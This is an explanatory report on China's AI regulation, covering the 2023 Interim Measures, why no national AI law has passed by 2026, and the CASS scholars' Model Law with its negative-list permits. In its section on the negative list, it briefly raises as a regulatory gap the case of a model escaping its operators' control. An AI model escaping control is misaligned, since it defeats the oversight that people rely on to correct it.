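# China's proposed Artificial Intelligence Law: from the Interim Measures of 2023 to the drafts of 2026

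## Why are China's generative AI rules called "interim", and what could a law do that they cannot?

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. Since 15 August 2023 it has regulated chatbots, image generators and similar services through ministry-level rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The State Council, China's cabinet, put a national AI law into its plans in 2023, but by November 2026 the legislature had not passed one. Several groups of legal scholars have published drafts of such a law, but these have no official standing.

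### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, adopted the rules on 23 May 2023 and published them that July. Six other bodies also signed the order issuing the Interim Measures (2023): the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security.

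Under Article 2, the rules cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 extends this to providers who offer a model through a programming interface. The rules don't cover a company or university that develops or uses a model without offering it to the domestic public, such as a bank that runs a model only for its own staff or a laboratory training a model it has not released. Article 20 lets the CAC call on other bodies to take "technical measures" against a service that reaches Chinese users from abroad and breaks the rules.

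Every provider within scope must use lawfully sourced training data, label generated images and video, and stop and report illegal output. Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase comes from 2018 provisions on security assessments for internet services, which broadly describe the services it covers. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms repeat the phrase without defining it. According to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024), a guide by practising lawyers, the phrase could be read so broadly that most providers file anyway. The guide describes two filings, one for the algorithm and a longer, more demanding one for the generative model itself. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration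 issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers file through their local cyberspace office, and 48 new services completed the process in January and February 2026.

The CAC's consultation draft of April 2023 was much stricter than the final Interim Measures. A comparison of the two texts by Han Kun Law Offices (2023) shows that the draft required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before launch and required users to give their real identities. It also gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final version dropped all of these provisions, added the exclusion for research and development, and added the word "interim" to the title.

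### What "interim" means

"Interim" translates the Chinese word *zanxing*, roughly "in force for the time being". It marks rules that their makers expect to revisit, but those rules are as binding as any others. The label doesn't imply an end date, and Article 24 of the Interim Measures gives only the date they took effect.

No general expiry rule applies to the Interim Measures either. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how China makes legislation, does set time limits on some provisional powers. When the legislature delegates lawmaking power to the State Council, the delegation normally lasts five years at most (Article 13). A local government that issues a temporary rule in place of a local regulation must go to the local legislature if it wants to keep the measures in force after two years (Article 93). The articles on ministries' rules contain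 no such limit.

It is less clear why this set of rules was called "interim". The better explanation seems to be the general approach that McLellan and colleagues describe as "regulation first, legislation second". They also suggest that departments may call a joint rule "interim" when it takes effect before they have settled who is responsible for what. This is consistent with the history of the rules, since the CAC issued the April draft alone and without the word, while the final text had seven signatories and included it. It is less consistent with a later case. In December 2025 the CAC, again alone, published draft rules on AI companions and other human-like services, and the title given in Jia and Long's (2026) commentary already included "interim". The final version, which Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) attributes to five departments, kept the label when it took effect on 15 July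 2026. The label therefore looks more like a habit for new technology than a sign that departments were still negotiating their responsibilities.

There is no sign that the Interim Measures had been revised or replaced by December 2026. The CAC was still applying them in September, when its notice of newly filed generative AI services (2026) added 124 services for July and August. In October, Zhong (2026) cited them as current law in an article on AI legislation for the *Procuratorate Daily*, the state prosecutors' newspaper.

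Provisional rules can last a long time, or lose the label when they are amended. China's market regulator issued interim provisions on its penalty procedures in December 2018 and dropped "interim" from the title when it amended them in July 2021, about two and a half years later (*Provisions on Administrative Penalty Procedures for Market Regulation*, 2021). The Interim Measures have already lasted longer than that. The State Council also uses the label. *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), translated by China IP Law Update, lists "provisional" regulations on state-owned assets and "provisional" measures on investment advice among the texts due for amendment.

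### What a departmental rule may not do

The Interim Measures are what Chinese law calls a departmental rule, which ministries or agencies make. Article 99 of the Legislation Law ranks such rules below administrative regulations, which the State Council makes, and ranks both below laws, which come from the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, or its Standing Committee (NPCSC). Under Article 92, when a matter falls to several departments, they can either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or issue a joint rule. The seven departments behind the Interim Measures issued a joint rule.

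The upper two ranks contain almost nothing specifically on AI. In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) found that China had no law or administrative regulation specifically on AI, only departmental rules and lesser documents. *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, April 2026) describes the same structure, with more rules in it.

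Rank matters because two other statutes reserve certain powers for the upper levels: the *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003) and the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021).

| Instrument | Maker | Can it create a permit? | Which penalties can it create? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or NPCSC | Yes | Any, including detention |
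| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, where no law governs the matter | Any except loss of personal freedom, within the limits of existing laws |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | No | Warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines, where higher law is silent |

A permit, or administrative licence, is official permission for a particular activity, given after the authorities examine an application (Article 2 of the Licensing Law). Laws, administrative regulations and formal State Council decisions may create permits (Article 14). Local legislatures and provincial governments have narrower powers to do so (Article 15), and permits cannot be created in any other way (Article 17). Ministries can spell out how an existing permit works but cannot add a new one (Article 16). The Interim Measures therefore could not create a permit, and Article 23 of the Measures only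 requires providers to obtain one where a law or administrative regulation demands it.

Under Article 13 of the Penalty Law, the State Council limits the fines that departmental rules can set. Its 2021 notice on implementing the law set the limit at 100,000 yuan (around $14,000), or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm people's life and health or financial security. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. The fine in the April 2023 draft reached the ordinary limit, which is a trivial sum for a large technology company.

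Under the final text, regulators apply the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Those penalties can be heavier, but they cover only conduct that the statutes themselves prohibit. For other conduct, Article 21 provides for warnings, criticism, orders to correct and, in serious cases, an order to suspend the service. The legal basis for suspension is slightly doubtful, because the Penalty Law counts an order to suspend business as a penalty (Article 9), and it is not among the penalties that a departmental rule may create. One can argue that a temporary halt to one service is a corrective step rather than a penalty. However, the State Council's notice told departments not to create penalties under other names, and a provider could cite it when challenging a suspension in court.

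The broadest limit is Article 91 of the Legislation Law, which bars a departmental rule from cutting people's rights, adding to their obligations or enlarging the issuing department's own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. New AI rules therefore have to rest on statutes written for other purposes. The Interim Measures name four, and the regulators' *Questions and Answers on the Interim Measures* present the rules as a way to implement them. The later draft on human-like services names eight laws and regulations, from the Civil Code to the rules protecting minors online. Jia and Long remark that the regulator had little choice without an AI statute.

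The Interim Measures' low rank also limits their use in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, explained that judges can use them to decide how much care a provider should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns or has infringed a copyright.

### Filing as a licence in practice

On paper, China does not license generative AI under the Interim Measures, because a filing only gives the regulator information for its records, while a license would require its approval before a service starts. In practice, McLellan and colleagues report that regulators treat the filings "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration" and withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe. App stores and other private intermediaries often do the first round of enforcement. This account comes from practitioners and gives no figures on how many applicants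 fail or wait. The official notices do not contradict it, since they list only the services that were accepted.

The regulator can already hold back a model, but one thing a statute could add is protection for applicants, by replacing the filing with a formal permit. Under the Licensing Law, an authority must approve an applicant who meets the legal conditions, and must explain any refusal and state how to appeal (Article 38). It has 20 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise (Article 42). A filing does not automatically carry any of these guarantees, so a permit might be better for a developer waiting for a decision.

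A statute would also give the state more power. The scholars' proposals for a "negative list" of AI products that need a permit depend on that power. A statute could make launching a listed product without permission an offence in its own right, impose fines far above 100,000 yuan, and cover models that developers have not offered to the public.

Since no law governs the matter, the State Council could also create an AI permit by administrative regulation, without a vote in the legislature. Either way, the drafters would have to justify it. Article 12 allows permits for activities that bear directly on matters such as state security, public security or the safety of life and property, but under Article 13 they are unnecessary where competition, industry self-discipline or later supervision would suffice. Article 19 requires the drafters to consult, through hearings or similar means, and to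 explain why the permit is needed and how it would affect the economy. A law would also outrank everything the State Council and the ministries have issued, and only a law can define crimes and their punishments (Article 11 of the Legislation Law).

### How a bill becomes law

The full NPC meets once a year, and its Standing Committee (NPCSC) passes most laws in between. Many bills start in the State Council. Both bodies publish yearly legislative plans, and the Legislation Law requires the State Council to coordinate its plan with the NPCSC's (Article 73). The Council of Chairpersons, the small group that runs the NPCSC's business, must approve the NPCSC's plan and can revise it midway. It approved the 2026 plan in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

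Listing a law in a plan has no legal effect. A ministry or the State Council's legislative affairs department usually then writes the bill. Article 57 allows the drafters to bring in outside experts or entrust the work to a research institution, which is one way scholars' ideas can enter an official text. The State Council submits the finished bill, and the Council of Chairpersons decides whether to put it on the agenda, refer it to a specialist committee first, or advise the sponsor to improve it (Article 29).

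The NPCSC normally considers a bill at three of its meetings before voting (Article 32). Two are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough in an emergency or for a narrow bill with broad agreement (Article 33). Unless the chairpersons decide otherwise, the draft goes out for public comment for at least 30 days (Article 40). The bill passes if a majority of all the committee's members vote for it, and the president then signs an order to promulgate the law (Articles 44 and 47). The vote and the signing can happen on the same day, as they did on 26 June 2026 for a revised trademark law, which Xinhua reported in *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026).

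The middle steps take the most time. The NPCSC received a revision of the bankruptcy law in September 2025 and did not begin its second reading until 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026). If serious disagreement stalls a bill for two years, the chairpersons may drop it (Article 45 of the Legislation Law).

Passing an AI law would not automatically repeal the Interim Measures. Article 107 of the Legislation Law calls for rules that conflict with a higher law to be amended or annulled, and Article 66 normally gives departments a year to write any supporting rules that a new law requires. Unless the AI law itself repealed them, the Interim Measures could stay in force alongside it for some time.

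## How far has the AI law got in official plans, and why has it not been passed?

In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law by name. Its 2026 plan has no such bill, only a promise to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. By early December 2026 there was no sign of an official draft, and no AI bill had reached the NPCSC's agenda.

| Year | State Council plan | NPCSC yearly plan |
|---|---|---|
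| 2023 | "Artificial Intelligence Law" among bills in preparation | AI law still waiting for a place |
| 2024 | Same | Untitled project on AI's "healthy development", review as circumstances allow |
| 2025 | No bill, only a promise to "advance" AI legislation | Same |
| 2026 | No bill, but a promise to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation | Same |

### From a named bill to a general promise

The State Council (2023) released its first plan to mention an AI law, the *2023 Legislative Work Plan*, on 6 June 2023. The plan's annex lists 17 bills due to go to the NPCSC, each with the ministry responsible for drafting it, and another 34 that the State Council was only "preparing" to submit, with no drafters named. The AI law was in the second group. On 8 June, *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the draft would go to the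 NPCSC that year, which the State Council had not promised.

Bills "in preparation" have no deadline, and their outcomes vary widely. The national parks law and the hazardous chemicals safety law were listed in the same sentence as the AI law, and Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, reported both as enacted in his review of the previous year, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026). But nine of the 34 bills, including the telecommunications law and revisions of the railway and insurance laws, were still "in preparation" in May 2026.

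The AI law stayed in the second group in 2024, when the State Council had 21 bills due for submission (Wininger, 2024, *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*). The State Council's *2025 Legislative Work Plan* (2025) lists 16 bills due and another 25 in preparation, but the AI law is in neither group. The only remaining reference is a promise, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI".

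The State Council gave no reason for the change. It may have adopted the legislature's wording, since the NPCSC was already using "healthy development" in 2024 and the two bodies have to coordinate their plans.

The NPCSC had been more cautious from the start. In September 2023 it released a plan for its whole term, which ends in 2028. According to NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the legislature, the plan has 79 projects in Category I and 51 lower-priority projects in Category II. Category III is for topics that need more research. SESEC (2023), a European standardization project in China, listed the entries most relevant to its work. The list includes a telecommunications law and a digital economy promotion law in Category II, and data ownership and network governance in Category III, but no AI law.

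AI appears at the very end of the NPCSC's *2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). The plan first lists 16 bills already under review and 23 due for a first review, then a set of "preparatory" projects. This last list ends, after the titled bills, with a group of untitled projects on taxation, network governance and "the healthy development of AI". The NPCSC asked the bodies concerned to step up research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances allow".

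NPC Observer (2024) describes the titled bills on the preparatory list as "backup projects" that will probably pass eventually but were unlikely to come up that year. Untitled projects are even further from passing. The NPCSC's *2025 Legislative Work Plan* (2025) and the 2026 plan left the AI wording unchanged.

Other topics in that group have moved much faster. In 2024 the same sentence called for research on a comprehensive finance law. A year later both the State Council and the NPCSC had it on their main lists, with four agencies drafting it, and by November 2026 it was before the NPCSC. Network governance seems to have produced a titled bill too, because the State Council's 2026 plan lists a cybercrime law among the bills in preparation. AI has been in the yearly plans for as long as either topic but still has no titled bill.

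The State Council's 2026 plan, published on 11 May, lists 14 bills due, 28 in preparation and 24 administrative regulations due for adoption or revision, none of them specifically about AI. In the preamble, the State Council promises that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated" (translation by China IP Law Update). This is stronger than the 2025 wording, which mentioned neither speed nor a comprehensive text. The State Council also promises better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, security and particular uses of AI, but does not say whether this or the comprehensive legislation will come first.

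"Comprehensive legislation" could mean a State Council regulation rather than a law passed by the legislature. The 2025 plan contained a similar one-line promise on outward investment, which in 2026 became a State Council regulation due that year, with three ministries drafting it. AI could take the same route, although a single precedent is weak evidence. An AI bill is also still possible even though none is on the lists, because each plan leaves room for projects that the Communist Party's leadership assigns separately.

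### What officials said in 2026

Officials became more definite about AI legislation over the year but never gave a date. In his March report to the full NPC, Zhao listed more than 30 laws that the NPCSC would "formulate" or "revise". For AI, he promised only to "strengthen legislative research".

Three days later Justice Minister He Rong, whose ministry coordinates the State Council's legislative work, promised faster research on AI legislation. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) also reports that she promised regulations on airspace management that year. Even that promise was optimistic, since the State Council's plan in May listed those regulations as still in preparation.

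After the plan came out, officials talked about legislation rather than research. On 27 May Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng said the ministry would speed up legislation to support AI's healthy development, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, mentioned the bill by name again, saying the commission would speed up "the legislative process of the AI Law", the technology news site TMTPost (2026) reported.

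In early November, Yang Xiangbin of the Justice Ministry called at a Beijing seminar for progress on AI-related legislation, according to the *Beijing News* (2026). After an NDRC press conference on 3 November, the business magazine Caixin (2026) reported that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation.

The NDRC's interest suggests that the government may want a law with a good deal of industrial support, though Jiang did not describe the bill's contents. He mentioned it at the end of a list of plans for the AI industry, after citing more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models, and presented it as part of a balance between development and security.

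The planned AI law had not reached the legislature's agenda by November. The proposed agenda for the NPCSC's session of 25–28 August, which Yicai (2026) published, includes bills on medical insurance, farmland, bankruptcy and road safety, but none on AI. The only AI item on the agenda for 2–6 November, which Xinhua published, is an agreement to establish an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The State Council had asked the NPCSC to ratify the agreement, and Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) describes senior lawmakers reviewing a draft decision to do so.

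### Why there is no bill yet

Officials usually say the AI law has not been passed because conditions are not "ripe". In 2023, a group of NPC delegates led by Fang Lan proposed an AI law. According to Changhao Wei's *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023* (2024), the NPC committee responsible for science replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and on liability for harm. The committee said it would urge them to draft faster, so that the law could enter a yearly NPCSC plan "when the conditions are ripe". Two years later, Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the AI law in the committees' reports.

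The fullest official explanation came in July 2024 from Wang Hongyu, head of the research office of the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported his speech at a conference on internet law. Wang accepted that AI carried risks but warned against exaggerating them. He said too much concern for safety could hold the technology back and make China lose its competitive position, and that failing to develop was itself the greatest insecurity. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which is often blamed for slowing the country's car industry.

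Wang wanted lawmakers to start with existing legal tools. Courts and legislators could interpret existing laws to settle questions such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles. Where a problem was urgent, the legislature could amend an existing law or pass a short, narrow one. A general AI law would cover the basic issues common to the whole field and would have to fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

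Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), made a similar case in an interview with Chen Lei for the *Legal Daily* (2026). He is not a government official, and a team led from his own academy has published a full draft law, the Model Law, since 2023. Zhi supports a single AI law eventually but wants rules for separate fields first. He argues that narrow rules have already worked against specific problems, such as misuse of facial recognition. He also argues that a law covering every industry could end up as a list of vague principles, because AI's uses differ so much between them. In the meantime, he says, court cases and local experiments would show national lawmakers what works.

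According to Zhi, the right time for a comprehensive law depends on how well lawmakers understand three things:

- how AI itself develops and changes
- how industries actually use it, which determines what the law should regulate and how strictly
- how existing AI rules and supervision work in practice

Zhi's tests cover sensible things to know before drafting a law, but they don't establish when to pass one. A government could use them to justify passing a law now or waiting another decade. The third test becomes easier to meet every year as regulators gain experience. The first may never be met if it requires the technology to settle down, since AI has changed greatly since 2023 and is still changing quickly.

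Supporters of an early law argue partly from gaps in the current rules. Fang's group pointed to unresolved problems of safety, ethics and privacy, and wanted a law that would protect human rights and set up a proper regulatory framework. Zhi concedes much of this and disagrees with them mainly about timing. He thinks the current rules do too little on the circulation of data, intellectual property and liability when AI causes harm. His priorities for the next three to five years include moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal rank at a suitable time.

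Another argument is that the industry needs a law. Developers want to know whether they can lawfully train on copyrighted material, and a ministry cannot rewrite copyright or liability law through a departmental rule. Zhi wants legislation to guarantee support for research spending and to give companies room to test products and make mistakes. Wang would answer that interpreting existing laws can provide some of this certainty sooner. That may be true of copyright, but interpreting existing laws would do little for research funding.

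One answer to the worry about vagueness came from Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, who said in the same interview that legislation should concentrate on an overall framework. It would identify the values and interests that the whole industry must take into account, and settle who decides which questions and by what procedure. Such a law wouldn't need detailed rules for every industry, but it would have to divide power between ministries, which may be the hardest part to agree on.

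The State Council's procedures slow the division of responsibilities between departments. Under its 2025 plan, a ministry whose draft touches on other departments' responsibilities must consult them fully. If the draft allocates responsibilities or creates permits, the ministry must also get the consent of the offices in charge of those matters. An AI law with a licensing system would need both consultation and consent. Under the plan, the Justice Ministry is to take major disputes to a higher level so that they don't drag on. No official has publicly blamed the AI law's delay on rivalry between departments, so this is only a plausible contributing cause.

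Geopolitechs concluded from Wang's speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years. The two-year minimum passed in July 2026 without a bill. The newsletter also expected technical standards and other non-binding guidance to matter more than a broadly worded law.

### What China uses instead

The most important change in national law has been an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which the NPCSC passed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Even this narrower project was slow, as the NPCSC had scheduled the amendment's first review for 2024 and had to list it again for 2025.

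The amendment added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for keeping AI reliable and under control. That seems generous, because the article mostly describes what the state will do. It creates no AI permit and sets no specific duties for developers. Its practical value may be that ministries can cite a statute that mentions AI safety when they write new rules.

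Local legislatures have gone further in promoting the industry. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted AI industry regulations in 2022, and more places have since followed or are preparing to. The state magazine *Liaowang* (2026) describes local AI legislation as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety. It also covers Hangzhou, Suzhou, Guangzhou and Xiamen. In its 2025 plan, the State Council tells local governments to make short, narrowly focused rules that suit local conditions.

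Local rules are a poor substitute for a national law, though, because they apply only within a city or province, while an AI service usually operates across the country. The State Council also screens local rules for conflicts with national law and for obstacles to a unified national market, which limits what a city can do on its own. National lawmakers can therefore learn more from local experiments about subsidies, data sharing and test zones than about how to license a powerful model.

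In the meantime, the courts are handling AI disputes. In May 2026 MLex reported that the Supreme People's Court was planning rules for AI cases, and on 7 September the court issued a 24-article opinion. Such guidance can make judgments more consistent where existing laws are open to interpretation, for example on liability or copyright. But courts act only once someone brings a case, so they cannot vet a model before its launch.

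## What would the Model Law license, and how?

The Model Law would require a regulator to vet certain kinds of AI before anyone develops or launches them. A team at CASS, the state academy of social sciences, published version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, led the team.

The Model Law is a scholars' draft, offered only as a reference for lawmakers. The English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, also gathered comments from five specialists in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). In his introduction, Graham Webster explains that scholars' drafts sometimes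 feed directly into official bills and sometimes lead nowhere. In 2005, for example, a CASS team finished a draft law on personal information at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

### What would go on the negative list

Article 23 requires a permit for AI products and services on a "negative list" and only a filing for all others. The name is a little misleading, because a company with a permit could develop and sell a listed product, though Johanna Costigan, a writer who took part in the forum, described what is on the list as "off-limits".

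A new National AI Office would lead the writing of the list and update it periodically. It would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm national security, the public interest, private rights or the economic order would suffer if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI. This test is mostly about sabotage and misuse. It doesn't clearly cover a medical system that gives bad advice while working as designed, or a model that escapes its operators' control without anyone interfering with it.

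The draft names no product, capability or size of model that must go on the list. Two of the forum's commentators saw this as a central weakness. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organization that arranged the English translation, found the text "hazy" on how officials would compile the list and how it would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology, which the drafters wanted to avoid.

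Companies would also have little protection if a change to the list meant that a product they already sell needed a permit. Under Article 73, the office must publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect, but it only has to publish later revisions promptly. The draft doesn't require the office to consult anyone or to give existing products a grace period.

This also raises a legal problem, since ministries can't create permits themselves. The drafters could answer that the law creates the permit and the office only decides where it applies. That answer would be more convincing if Article 23 had tighter criteria, because each addition to the list would extend the permit requirement to new companies without new legislation.

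Zhou Hui defended the list in *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays by legal scholars. He wrote that the drafters had decided against sorting all AI into levels of risk because the technology was changing quickly. Unclear levels, he argued, would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their compliance costs. A published list would be easier to follow than vague risk levels, but companies would still struggle to predict what the office would add next.

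### Getting and keeping a permit

Under Article 24, a company would need a permit before it researches, develops or provides anything on the list. The Interim Measures, by contrast, don't apply to unreleased models. Licensing research would let the regulator examine a dangerous project before there is a model to steal or misuse. But researchers would need permission to try out an idea, when they may not yet know what product will come of it.

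An applicant must be a legal person established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen (Article 25). It also needs:

- dedicated staff for quality, safety, human oversight and compliance
- systems for quality management, data security and ethics review
- technical safeguards and an emergency plan
- suitable premises, equipment and funding

These conditions rule out individuals, as well as foreign companies applying in their own name. A foreign company could presumably qualify through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen in charge. Article 41 requires foreign developers and providers whose AI affects China to set up an office or name a representative there, but naming a representative wouldn't be enough to get a permit.

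Some of the required documents suit finished products better than research. Under Article 26, applicants must submit a safety assessment and summaries of the logs from their technical safeguards. A company that hasn't started training its model can't produce either for it, and the draft has no simpler application for research.

The office has 10 working days for a preliminary review of the application and 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10 days (Article 27). Both periods seem to start when the office accepts the application, so the longest wait would be 55 days. The draft doesn't say whether the clock stops while an applicant supplies missing documents. The time limit for a decision is longer than the general one in the Licensing Law. The office must give written reasons if it refuses a permit.

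Article 52 requires a separate security review of any development or service that may affect national security, and the outcome is final. Harm to national security is one of the reasons for putting AI on the list, so many applicants might need to pass this review as well as get a license.

The office could suspend a permit if the holder broke the law and had a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated administrative penalties (Article 28). The article would allow the office to revoke the permit only after a suspension, if the holder failed to correct the problem in time or had another incident or penalty.

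Each permit would have a fixed scope and an expiry date, though the draft doesn't specify how long permits should last. The holder would have to apply again if it went beyond that scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risks (Article 29). This is sensible in principle, because a model that is safe for engineers may not be safe for children. But almost any upgrade changes the risks slightly, and the article doesn't specify how large a change would require a new application.

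### Filing and foundation models

A provider whose product isn't on the list could launch first and file within 10 working days (Article 44). It would submit its contact details, a description of the product and its algorithms, and its own safety assessment. If the documents are complete, the authority must accept the filing within 30 working days and publish a filing number (Article 45). The draft gives officials no power to refuse a complete filing because they think the product is unsafe.

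Filing under the Model Law would be easier for providers of generative AI than it is now, because regulators can currently withhold acceptance. But many more companies would have to file, since the requirement would cover every commercial AI provider, including one that sells software for inspecting factory parts.

A provider that filed would still have to test its product before launch (Article 33), manage risks throughout the product's life (Article 38) and audit its data, models and output at least every two years (Article 46). Providers of listed products would also have to ensure that people could intervene or take over at any time while the AI was operating autonomously (Article 50).

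Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on, have further duties under Article 43, whether or not their models are on the list. They must manage security risks, set fair rules for companies that use their models, and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

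In the forum, Qiheng Chen welcomed these duties as progress on the Interim Measures, which treat the developer of a model and the company selling a service built on it as the same kind of provider. Chen also noted that the draft would make developers help these companies explain their algorithms and assess risks, so that developers couldn't use contracts or business secrets to avoid responsibility. However, the draft doesn't define a foundation model or set a minimum size, so a small laboratory could need an outside supervisory body for a modest model.

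### How one model would move through the system

Suppose a software company trains a language model for its own staff, later releases it to the public, and then gives it a major upgrade. The table compares what version 1.0 of the Model Law would require with what the current rules require.

| Step | Model Law, on the list | Model Law, not on the list | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for internal use | Permit before development starts | No permit or filing, but testing and risk management | Not covered |
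| Public release | Permit that covers public provision | Filing within 10 working days after launch | Security assessment and filing if the service could influence public opinion, in practice before launch |
| Major upgrade | New permit if the risks change | Updated filing if the filed details change | Updated algorithm filing if the filed details change |

The company would first have trouble knowing whether it needed a permit. The list covers products and services, but a language model can become part of many products. If the office listed medical diagnosis, for example, a company training a general model might not know whether to apply. It could wait until it had a medical product in mind, but by then it might already have done much of the development that needs a permit.

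If the model were on the list, the company might wait up to 165 days for decisions, assuming it applied separately at each step and each review took the full 55 days. One application might cover both development and release, which would save time. Upgrades would probably be the bigger burden, because developers often release several versions a year and each could need a new review.

If the model were not on the list, the company could release it sooner than under current practice. But this advantage might not last if the existing rules stayed in force. Article 39 of the Model Law requires companies to carry out any safety assessments that are mandatory under other national rules, and these could include the one in the Interim Measures.

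### A single regulator and its penalties

The National AI Office would be responsible for developing and managing AI (Article 12). Besides running the permit system, it would write rules, organize standards, monitor risks and investigate violations (Article 51). It could summon companies to explain themselves and suspend risky activities (Article 54). It would also run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under supervision with reduced liability (Article 56). If foreign organizations or individuals harmed China through their AI activities, the office could put them on a separate "negative list" and restrict or ban their AI work there (Article 59).

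Shi explained the need for a single office with a Chinese expression, "nine dragons governing water", which describes several agencies claiming authority over the same subject. China had already tried to solve this problem in privacy law by making the CAC the coordinator, but several ministries still share the work. Shi argued that the new office would need specific powers, and that the law would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. The draft gives the office specific powers but doesn't limit those of other departments. It only requires them to cooperate according to their responsibilities.

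Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, was concerned about overlap between laws as well as between agencies. Companies already have to assess risks and keep records under China's data protection law, and could meet some of the Model Law's duties through that work. But the two laws divide companies into different roles, which would complicate contracts and liability. Overlapping filings and security assessments would add to the work.

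Chen raised a more basic question about which AI harms existing laws can't address. Competition and privacy authorities already handle some of the problems AI causes. A new office would be easiest to justify for work that no existing agency has the expertise or authority to do, such as testing powerful general-purpose models before release. The draft goes much further by putting a single office in charge of almost all AI.

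The fines are far higher than ministries can set in their own rules. A company that seriously breaches its duties under Articles 34 to 51 could be fined up to 50 million yuan (around $7 million) or 4% of its previous year's revenue (Article 61). The managers responsible could each be fined up to 1 million yuan.

Working without a permit carries a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue and an order to stop (Article 63). A large company could owe a huge sum, but a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing. Article 63 mistakenly cites Article 32, which lets people ask the office for clarification, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The Chinese text of Article 64 has a similar mistake, so the drafters probably renumbered the articles without updating every reference. These errors are easy to fix, but a court couldn't safely impose a fine until someone fixed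 them.

### What changed in later versions

The CASS team published version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the first version. A short notice from the law firm Akin, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), describes it as an update on safety and the division of responsibilities.

Version 2.0, released on 16 April 2024, was a larger project. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. The draft could influence official work through these advisers.

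The new version kept the negative list and the permits for both research and services. Its main concession was to relax the filing rules. Zhou Hui explains that providers of unlisted products would have to file only once they reached a certain number of users, and companies that only researched unlisted AI wouldn't have to file at all. This would help small companies, but it wouldn't make it easier to develop AI on the list.

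The forum's commentators had worried more about the length and clarity of the list than about licensing research itself. The drafters' general answer was that clear rules help the industry. Costigan quotes one of them, Wang Jun, who argued that consumers' distrust was limiting AI's growth and that clear obligations could "significantly improve the business environment". This is a reasonable argument for regulating products people use, but it is less persuasive for research, since consumers never see most experiments and a permit would still delay them.

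The drafters also kept the single regulator, and Zhou Hui gave the same "nine dragons" reason as Shi had. Version 2.0 added a committee of experts to study ethical questions and guide ethics reviews. The committee might improve the office's decisions, but it wouldn't settle which powers the CAC and other agencies would have to give up.

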